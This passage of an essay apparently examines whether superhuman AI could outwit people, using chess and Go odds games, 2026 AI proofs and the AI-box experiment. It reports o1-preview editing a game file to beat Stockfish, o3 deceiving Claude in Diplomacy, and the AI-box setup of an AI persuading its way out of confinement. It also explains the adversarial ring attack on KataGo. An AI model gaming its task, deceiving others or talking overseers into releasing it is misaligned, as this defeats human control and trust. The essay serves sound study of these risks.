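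Testers can measure adaptation speed, but the result depends on how long the test lasts. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2 points, and then earns a full point every round. After 100 rounds, the quick learner leads by 90 points to 36. After 1,000 rounds, it trails by 900 to 936. The Legg-Hutter score already favors fast learning to some extent, because mistakes made while learning reduce the agent's reward.

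LeCun and his colleagues want the machine to learn useful tasks that people cannot do, as well as those they can. They deliberately leave "useful" undefined. The definition an evaluator chooses could decide the result, much as the choice of language can decide a Legg-Hutter score.

Still, the ability to adapt quickly is closer to what a machine would need to outwit people than a good average is. A swindler whose Friday call stops working needs another scheme. But most new tasks, such as learning a language, don't change in response to the learner's progress, while a firm that detects a new fraud can change its rules again.

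### One adaptive opponent

Even a large difference in average ability may not predict who would win a particular contest. *Universal Intelligence* compares Deep Blue with a very simple learning program that records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one, but tries a random action 10% of the time. The simple program has a higher Legg-Hutter score because it can learn easy patterns in many environments where Deep Blue is useless, but it would lose to Deep Blue at chess every time.

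Individual people hardly affect the score, because describing an environment that contains a particular person would take a huge number of bits. If it took a million, the environment's weight would be 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. A machine could lose every contest with that person, and its score would be the same to hundreds of thousands of decimal places as if it had won them all.

An opponent who can predict the machine may not need to match its intelligence. Leike and Hutter's environment defeats AIXI because they based it on AIXI's first move. Similarly, the man with the $10 notes can count on a sensible player to say yes.

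Prediction becomes harder when both sides attempt it. If each player simulates the other to predict it, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that this produces an infinite loop. AIXI also assigns zero probability to the true situation when its opponent is another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and an environment containing an AIXI is not computable.

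Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because each player must give some probability to the strategy the other is actually using. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that regard themselves as part of the world they predict. These results show that highly intelligent players can hold consistent beliefs about each other, but not that the more intelligent one will win.

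AIXI has no advantage in some games. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player who decides by tossing a coin will win half the time on average against AIXI, because there is no pattern to discover. An accountant shouldn't approve payments by tossing a coin, but picking payments at random for a second check would make the checks hard to plan around.

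Some researchers have tried to build tests that include capable opponents. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) notes that adding other agents achieves little if they are unintelligent. It describes a method that starts with randomly generated agents and, in each later generation, gives more weight to those that did well in the previous one. The opponents should therefore improve, although the result is still an average over many of them. *From AGI to ASI* suggests zero-sum contests as a possible way to test machines beyond human level. Chess programmers already have their programs play each other, since no human is strong enough to test them.

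## Chess and Go programs: what beating every human involves

Google DeepMind's comparison between a machine and thousands of experts is impossible to run, but anyone can play a chess program and see who wins. In chess, the machine also faces an opponent who is trying to stop it, which is not true of most tests of AI. Programs have been able to beat the best humans at chess since Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, and at Go since DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in 2016. Players have since measured how big a handicap the programs can overcome, and researchers have found a way for much weaker players to beat one of the best programs.

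### Elo ratings

Chess organisations use a player's results to calculate an Elo rating. Only the gap between two players' ratings matters. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, a player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−gap/400</sup>)

where the gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's. With no gap, each player expects 0.5. A player who is 400 points ahead expects 1/1.1, or 0.91, and one who is 800 points ahead expects 1/1.01, or 0.99. Every 400 points therefore multiplies the odds by ten, from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1.

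Magnus Carlsen of Norway has the highest human rating, which ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) gives as 2804 in December. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind, so Carlsen would expect to score 0.517 points per game against either of them. In May, CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against one another, rated the strongest program, Stockfish 17.1, at 3792 for fast games. That is 988 points above Carlsen, who would expect to score 3.4 points in 1,000 games against it, or about seven draws and 993 losses.

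That figure is less precise than it looks. Carlsen's rating comes from games against people and Stockfish's from games against programs, and very few games connect the two groups. The program's rating also varies between lists. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates a newer version, Stockfish 18, between 3553 and 3665 depending on the time allowed. At those ratings, Carlsen would score 7 to 13 points in 1,000 games. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports ratings of 3829 and 4093 for the same program in two variants of chess, and advises readers to compare several lists. Carlsen would have no realistic chance in a match on any of these figures, but Stockfish's lead is uncertain by hundreds of points.

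The programs are still improving. Stockfish's developers released version 19 in September 2026 and say it is up to 44 points stronger than version 18. By the formula, it would score up to 0.56 per game against version 18. Version 18 must therefore make mistakes, although no human can regularly exploit them.

Most games between the best programs are draws, including three-quarters of Stockfish 17.1's games on the CCRL list. Chess players generally believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect player could not force a win against a program that made no serious mistakes. Programs beat people so often because people make many more serious mistakes than programs do.

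### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what a spectator predicts by betting on the stronger player without knowing which moves will be played. He imagines Kasparov playing Mr. G, a grandmaster not good enough to compete for the world championship. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, his best guess for either player is the move that looks best to Yudkowsky himself, so believing that Kasparov is better changes none of his predictions about moves.

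The belief does change his prediction about how the game will end. An enormous number of final positions are possible, and he expects one in which Kasparov has won. The Elo formula gives Kasparov, at his peak rating of 2851, an expected score of about 0.81 points per game against a grandmaster rated 2600.

To make this prediction, a spectator has to know that Kasparov is trying to win. If he had secretly agreed to lose, his skill would help him make the loss look convincing. The spectator also needs a record of past results, because a weak player cannot tell from the moves who is stronger. Chess provides both, but writers who use it to argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity have no such record for the contest they are predicting.

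Yudkowsky's related idea of efficiency concerns individual choices. A machine is efficient relative to people if no person can see how to improve on its choices. He compares this to a share price in an efficient market, which may turn out to be too high or too low, but ordinary investors cannot tell which in advance. If a grandmaster thinks Stockfish has overlooked a better move, the grandmaster has probably overlooked something. Efficiency does not require perfection. Stockfish 18 makes mistakes, but a person looking at its moves could rarely identify them.

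A program can play well in nearly all positions and still fail in a few. Chess players have long known about fortresses, positions in which the side with fewer pieces has a barrier the other side cannot break. A program may evaluate such a position as winning even though a good club player can see that it is a draw.

### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

In an odds game, the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, so the result shows how much material better play can make up for. In three official matches against grandmasters, the program Komodo Dragon played without one of its knights and won three games, drew eight and lost ten. According to *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024), this was the best result in official matches of that kind up to then.

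Programs have since become much better at this. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program based on a neural network, and volunteers have developed versions of it for odds games. By December 2025, these versions had completed more than a million games on the free website Lichess.

Most of those games were fast and informal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test. Nineteen strong players met at a chess club, with precautions against cheating and prize money for wins and draws. Each had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed (a few minutes for a whole game) and played up to 12 opponents at once on a home computer.

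Leela started 31 of the games without a rook. It won 18, drew eight and lost five, scoring 71%. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 71% is 155 points stronger than the opposition. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed at a level of 2321 without a rook. The true figure may be higher, because many of the players were teenagers or young adults who had probably improved faster than their ratings.

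The table gives results and estimates for several handicaps, with their approximate sizes in pawns. The size for a queen in return for a knight is the queen's value minus the knight's. The "even" rating is the estimated strength at which a human would score 50%.

| Leela's handicap | Size | Slow games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | Won both; even at about 2600 | |
| Rook | 4 | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5; even at about 2400 | Against top-50 grandmasters: won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
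| Queen, in return for a knight | 5 | | One titled player finished ahead |
| Two knights | Slightly over 5 | Won 1, drew 3, lost 1; even at about 2000 | |
| Queen | 8 | | Even at nearly international master level |

For comparison, grandmasters usually have ratings of 2500 or more and international masters, who hold the next title down, about 2400.

The result for a queen in return for a knight comes from a public challenge in early 2026, which the grandmaster Larry Kaufman describes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who won more games than they lost over 30 in a row. At first players had three minutes per game, and Leela scored over 86% against the strong ones, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong,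 one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The runner-up lost by 32 to 25, and nobody else came close.

Every move Leela could make in these games would lose against perfect play, so the right move depends on the opponent's weaknesses as well as on the position. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that the best moves matter much less in odds chess than creating and maintaining tension. Leela may even sacrifice more pawns to keep the position complicated. Checking the game with an ordinary chess program would turn up many apparent improvements, but playing them would often reduce Leela's chances, because simpler positions are easier for a human to win.

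Even with an extra rook, the humans in Jerusalem had to play very accurately to win. Lichess gives each player an accuracy percentage based on how much their moves worsen their position according to Stockfish. No human won a rook-odds game in Jerusalem with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90% to 92%. One serious error usually made the game close, and then several smaller ones decided it.

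These results suggest that greater skill can make up for a lot of missing material, although the loss still weakens a program greatly. A program rated somewhere above 3500 in equal games plays at about 2600 without a knight, a drop of roughly 1,000 points. Removing a rook instead lowers the rating by about 200 more, and removing two knights may lower it by another 400, although that last estimate is based on only five games. Skill can't make up for every loss, because no player, however good, can checkmate with only a king.

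Longer games help the humans a great deal, though less than an extra knight does. At rook odds, Leela performed at 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the slow games, a drop of 588 points. Leela moved quickly in both, so nearly all the benefit of the extra time went to the humans. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the usual gap in quality between blitz and slow chess is slightly smaller, at around 500 points. With ten minutes to study a position, a strong player will find many traps they would miss in ten seconds.

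Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day. He also credited his eventual success partly to practice, since he had played many one-minute games against Leela when it started without a queen. He could learn from each game, while the program he faced stayed the same.

The prize rules also made the humans' task harder, because draws did not help them win the money. Players found it fairly easy to draw, since Leela would usually allow a repetition of moves when it was far behind. Someone who has more resources and only needs to avoid losing may need much less skill than these results seem to imply.

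### A repeatable way to beat KataGo

Leela's opponents had extra pieces to make up for their lack of skill, but researchers found a way to beat a superhuman Go program from an ordinary starting position. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes training a program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program stronger than any human professional.

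By 2023 a program trained to beat KataGo was winning more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it was still weak enough at Go that ordinary amateurs could beat it. During training it could use a copy of KataGo to check the reply to each move, which let it search for positions that KataGo handled badly.

In the most successful method, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's neural network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until the ring cannot be saved. The attacker captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game. A human player of moderate strength would see the danger many moves earlier.

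Wang and colleagues found that their program could still beat KataGo when KataGo examined as many as ten million positions before each move. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the program's method from its games and won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. He also beat other superhuman programs in the same way.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the improved versions. The researchers retrained their attacking program against the December 2023 version and won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer then added the newer attacks to the training data. The researchers retrained their program again, and it developed an attack that used a larger, oblong ring. This attack won 56% of games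 against the May 2024 version even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

The defences helped somewhat, since these win rates are well below 97%, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests that the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But a program that professionals cannot beat still lost more than half its games to a specialist. The differences between the rings hardly affect correct play, and people deal with all of them easily. The developer had taught KataGo to recognise particular rings but had not taught it the general idea that any ring can be captured.

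Amateurs beat the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. The formula works only if a player who beats strong opponents also tends to beat weak ones, which is usually true of humans.

A program can also have a high average win rate and still lose repeatedly to a much weaker player. Suppose it wins 9,990 out of 10,000 games against ordinary opponents. Someone who knows how to exploit it then plays 100 games and wins 97. The program's overall win rate falls only from 99.9% to 98.9%, yet that person can expect to beat it nearly every time and can teach the method to others.

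KataGo was easy to beat repeatedly partly because it does not learn during a match. A professional who lost a large ring of stones in the first game would watch for rings in the second. KataGo would not improve until its developer retrained it, and the attackers could meanwhile keep practising on a copy. Such a weakness would be harder to find, and might work only once, against a machine that learned as it played or that people could not copy.

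### Poker, Diplomacy and language models

Chess and Go players can both see the whole board. In poker, each player has cards that the others cannot see, so what a player appears to have also matters. Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. It played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. With a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand) of $100, its average win of 0.048 big blinds per hand would be nearly $5.

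Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, with no examples of human play. It calculated how often to bet, call or fold with each hand it might hold, then chose at random in those proportions so that opponents could not work out its cards from its bets. Bluffing emerged from these calculations, because opponents would fold if it bet only with good cards. Pluribus could mislead excellent players without adjusting to them individually, because poker has a small set of legal actions and a strategy that is hard to exploit even when opponents know it.

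Diplomacy is harder for programs because players usually need to form alliances, which the rules don't oblige anyone to honour. Seven players control European powers, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combined a language model for negotiating with a planning system that predicted what the other players would do. It played 40 games in an online league against 82 people and scored more than twice their average. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, which is very good but not superhuman.

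Cicero won at Diplomacy mostly through better tactics, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), in which Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues examined about two dozen further games. Its human opponents were better at deceiving and persuading one another, so its success does not show that it was unusually persuasive.

More recently, people have tried general language models not designed for these games. In June 2025 the media company Every had 18 models play Diplomacy against one another. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived the others. In one game Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when o3 organised a coalition against it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had been Gemini's ally, but o3 gained its support by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. It then betrayed Claude and won.

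That fits the definition of outwitting, since Claude would presumably have refused if it had understood o3's plan. But o3 outwitted another language model of 2025, not a person. Frontier models have since become much better at forming such plans, and probably at detecting them.

Poker results for language models require even more caution because luck matters so much. In October 2025, nine models played one another in PokerBattle, an online contest, and o3 made the biggest profit over about 3,800 hands. In no-limit hold'em, a player's result typically varies by around 10 big blinds per hand. Over 3,800 hands, luck would shift the average by about 10/√3,800, or 0.16 big blinds per hand, which is more than three times Pluribus's advantage over the professionals. Even after Brown and Sandholm used statistical methods to remove much of the luck from their Pluribus results, their margin of error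 was about half that advantage.

In February 2026 Google DeepMind added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena, a public competition for AI models that had begun with chess. In Werewolf, a few players have secret roles and try to avoid detection while the rest question one another and vote on whom to eliminate. Werewolf tests lying and detecting lies more directly than poker does. However, models are ranked by how they do against other models, so first place does not mean a model can fool people.

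### What fixed rules leave out

The rules of all these games make practice easy. KataGo could play millions of games against itself, and no one had to check who won because the rules determined it. A program cannot practise deceiving a bank's staff in the same way. It could rehearse with simulated employees, but a method that worked on them might depend on errors in the simulation.

Rules also prevent the weaker side from getting help. The organisers in Jerusalem had to stop players from consulting a chess program, because anyone with an extra rook and a copy of Stockfish would almost certainly have beaten Leela. The results therefore show how a person performs alone. Outside a game, someone facing a capable machine might use another machine, ask colleagues for advice, or wait a month before acting. A chess player can't get such help, and loses if the clock runs out.

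The same rules restrict the machine. Leela can't read its opponent's notes, bribe the arbiter or put its missing rook back on the board, because the software around it accepts only legal moves. An agent with access to the computer running the game may have other options. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave several language models a command line and told them to win against Stockfish. OpenAI's o1-preview was much too weak to win by playing chess, but in some of the tests it edited the file that stored the position, gave itself an overwhelming advantage, and won when Stockfish's side resigned. Stockfish's much greater chess skill didn't protect it, because it calculates from whatever position it receives.

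## The mathematical proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems answered several mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. Unlike chess, mathematics has no opponent, so a conjecture does not change in response to attempts to settle it. Three results, published in May, July and November, show what kind of reasoning the systems can do and why people could rely on it.

### Erdős's unit distance problem

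In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours one unit away and each pair is shared by two points.

A finer grid gives more pairs. If five steps along a row make one unit, then a point three steps across and four steps up is also exactly one unit away, since 3² + 4² = 5². Most points now have 12 partners instead of four, which makes about 6*n* pairs. Other carefully chosen grids give even more, but the number of partners per point grows very slowly with *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed *δ* above zero, however small, the number of pairs is below *n*<sup>1+*δ*</sup> once *n* is large enough.

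An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model had found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+*δ*</sup> pairs for some fixed positive *δ* and infinitely many *n*. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. The improvement is tiny at ordinary sizes, because *n*<sup>0.014</sup> reaches 10 only when *n* is about 10<sup>71</sup>. But the conjecture was about what happens as *n* grows without limit, so any fixed positive *δ* refutes it.

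The grids work because of how numbers factor in the Gaussian integers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more pairs at the same distance. Number theorists already had the tools to show that such systems exist but had not expected them to matter for points on a flat surface.

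OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. Its researchers were testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems that included this one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians can. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in the same article that the model did not invent anything fundamentally new. Several of the experts thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been richer, since it would probably have required new ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere.

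### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or squashes space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule never squashes anything flat, so two inputs that are close enough together give different outputs. The conjecture is that inputs far apart must then give different outputs too.

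In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that this was false. His whole argument was a single example, which he had found with the company's model Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post. The example turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
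- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). School algebra is enough to check these outputs. For example, the last of the three formulas gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second input.

Finding the example was much harder, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains on his blog in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With formulas of this size, the determinant could contain about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, all of which must vanish. Each formula has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

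Tao also shows where the example comes from. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics have three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic. Three different inputs therefore give the same output. These inputs are far apart, though, because a small change to an input cannot swap one factor for another. Tao calls it a miracle that, after some restrictions, three ordinary coordinates are enough to describe all the permitted inputs.

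The conjecture is still open for rules with two inputs. The three-input case was settled on the day of Alpöge's post, when *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the example with a proof-checking program called Isabelle.

### VP ≠ VNP

The November result is about two calculations on a square table of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant of the table is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table, both calculations use every product formed by taking one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has about 2.4 billion billion such products.

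A computer can still find the determinant of that table in a few thousand steps. Because of the minus signs, adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so the computer can repeat this until most entries are zero. Adding rows this way changes the permanent, and the best known methods for computing the permanent take about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for a table with *n* rows.

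In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. VP is roughly the class of formulas that a computer can work out by addition and multiplication in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³ or *n*<sup>10</sup>. VNP includes everything in VP, and its hardest members include the permanent. If the two classes differ, the permanent is not in VP and Valiant's conjecture is true.

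An internal research version of Claude proved that they do. Anthropic released the proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released its own about four hours later, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps has to grow at least as fast as

2<sup>*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup></sup> = *n*<sup>*c*(log *n*)<sup>1/3</sup></sup>

where *c* is some positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. In the second form, the exponent itself increases with *n*, so the required number of steps eventually overtakes *n*³, *n*<sup>10</sup> and every other fixed power. It does so slowly. If *c* were 1, the exponent would reach 10 only when *n* was 2<sup>1000</sup>. The best known methods take far more steps than this minimum, so the permanent may be much harder to compute than anyone has proved.

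Both proofs end with diagonalisation, a 19th-century technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it "the oldest trick in the book", but a much less familiar stage comes before it. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow, who studies how hard computations are, calls the result the most important in his field so far this year.

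### Why checking is easier than finding

Valiant's conjecture is an algebraic version of a more famous question, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The question is still open, but most researchers believe the answer is no. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of factoring. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but once you have 83 and 97, you can check them in seconds.

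Checking a proof can take far less work than finding it. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a mathematician could plausibly make any of ten moves at each one. There are 10<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, but someone who receives the finished proof has to examine only 100 steps, so people can rely on a proof they could never have found.

But they do make mistakes when they check long arguments, and Lean can help catch them. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the rules of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. Writing proofs in this form used to be extremely slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took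 about 20 person-years of work. In 2026 Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. In the theorem, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But the code also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so its statement is false. An expert would notice this immediately, but a mistake is much harder to notice in a statement that depends on thousands of lines of definitions. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

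The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November has 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without sleep. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in it. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was in Lean's standard library before the proof existed. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. The checkers worked from an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original contained something malicious, a precaution mathematicians do not usually need.

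Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein (2026) is working on a version that people can read, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. His draft of 22 November was already 265 pages long and still took thirteen of the main ingredients as given. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, worries about the growing gap between what machines have certified and what people understand. He expects future proofs to be too long and tangled for anyone to follow in a lifetime.

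Even then, people would not have to trust the model. A deceptive model could mislead mathematicians by hiding a trick in the statement of a theorem, but it could not get the proof checker Lean to accept an invalid step. An accountant on the phone with a swindler has no such program to check what the caller says.

### FrontierMath, elliptic curves and TASTE

On the unit distance problem, one model did better than a whole field had in almost 80 years. This resembles Google DeepMind's comparison with thousands of experts, but it covers only one problem, and AI models are much less impressive at some related tasks.

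FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When the group launched its hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Such a test can contain only problems whose answers the examiners already know.

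The search for unusual elliptic curves has no list of known answers to check against. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. A standard method turns known solutions into new ones, and starting from this one it gives *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000, then infinitely many others. The rank of a curve is, roughly, the number of separate starting solutions needed to generate all the rest, which is 1 for this curve.

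Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The previous increase, from 28 to 29, had taken people 18 years. But Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A computer can easily confirm that 32 solutions are independent of one another, so a lack of checking can't be what limited the searches. There may be hardly any curves with higher ranks, and nobody knows whether ranks have a limit.

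Models do worst when nothing can check their answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

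With only 92 pairs, luck typically moves a guesser's score by about five pairs in either direction, so a result slightly below chance may be due to luck. The labels are also the experts' opinions, so a model would lose marks for disagreeing with them even if it was right. But if this kind of judgement came with general ability, the newer models should have scored higher than the older ones, and they did not.

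### From proving theorems to outwitting people

Proving what our best mathematicians could not doesn't show that a machine could also outwit us. Mathematics does exercise some of the abilities needed. Anyone writing a proof about all cases has to answer every objection in advance, much as a swindler prepares an invoice before the accountant asks for one. The unit distance result also depended on seeing what others had missed, as winning at chess does. But proving a theorem doesn't require the machine to model anyone's beliefs or habits, conceal anything, or take any action besides writing.

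The best argument that the skill would transfer is that the systems are general. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was a general system, not one built for mathematics as Stockfish is built for chess. Whatever let it keep a long argument coherent and try unpromising routes without giving up could also help it plan a fraud. Some contests, such as breaking into a computer, resemble mathematics quite closely, because an agent finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked and can often practise on a copy first.

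The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a less direct argument. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had been watching AI's progress in fields where a machine can check the results, and he thinks AI research will progress similarly. On this view, progress in mathematics matters because it is a sign that machines will become good at AI research, and such machines could build successors that are good at everything else, including dealing with people.

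That argument depends on how much of AI research a machine can check. A researcher can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but deciding which of a hundred expensive experiments to run first is more a matter of taste. Patel grants in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the other side, put it above 50%. Both thought even the lower figure called for serious planning.

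Gamburd gives the main reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. A machine can use Lean to check whether it has succeeded, for free and without a human judge, and almost no other important field has anything like it. He also quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who observed in August that AI's successes were mostly counterexamples, found through wide knowledge and a willingness to explore paths that people would think unlikely to work. That describes the unit distance and Jacobian results well, but it has been less true since November, because the results on VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis are not counterexamples.

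Automatic checking also makes failed attempts harmless. In September, OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and they produced a proof in 88 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars. Most of that effort may have gone into ideas that led nowhere, but this would not have mattered. A model that finds a valid proof once in every thousand attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000, and checking the attempts with Lean will identify it.

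A machine that tried 3,000 stories on the same accountant would be caught almost at once, so it would have to spread its attempts over many accountants, as the swindler does. To improve at persuasion the way it improved at mathematics, a model would need a quick signal of whether each attempt had worked. Developers could provide one by recording whether people changed their minds, but every attempt would take some of a real person's time.

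## The AI-box experiment and trials of machine persuasion

In 2002, when no computer could hold a convincing conversation, Yudkowsky played the part of an AI to test whether one could persuade people to let it out of confinement. Researchers can now test persuasion with real AI systems, which in 2026 changed people's political opinions more than champion debaters did.

### The rules of the AI-box experiment

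One proposal for keeping a superintelligent machine safe is to put it in a "box", a sealed computer whose only link to the world is a text channel to a person. The machine could not leave until that person, the gatekeeper, was convinced that it was safe. Some people who liked the idea told Yudkowsky that they could keep saying no. He replied that a mind far beyond ours would make the gatekeeper want to say yes, and could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

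He offered to play the AI against them in a private online chat lasting at least two hours. If he was still in the box at the end, he would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. He wrote the full rules only after the second game, though he says he had already followed the ones that applied to the AI.

The AI player may lie, threaten or promise anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so it does not count if the AI player tricks them into typing "you are out" or gets them to accept a blueprint for a device that a real AI could use to escape.

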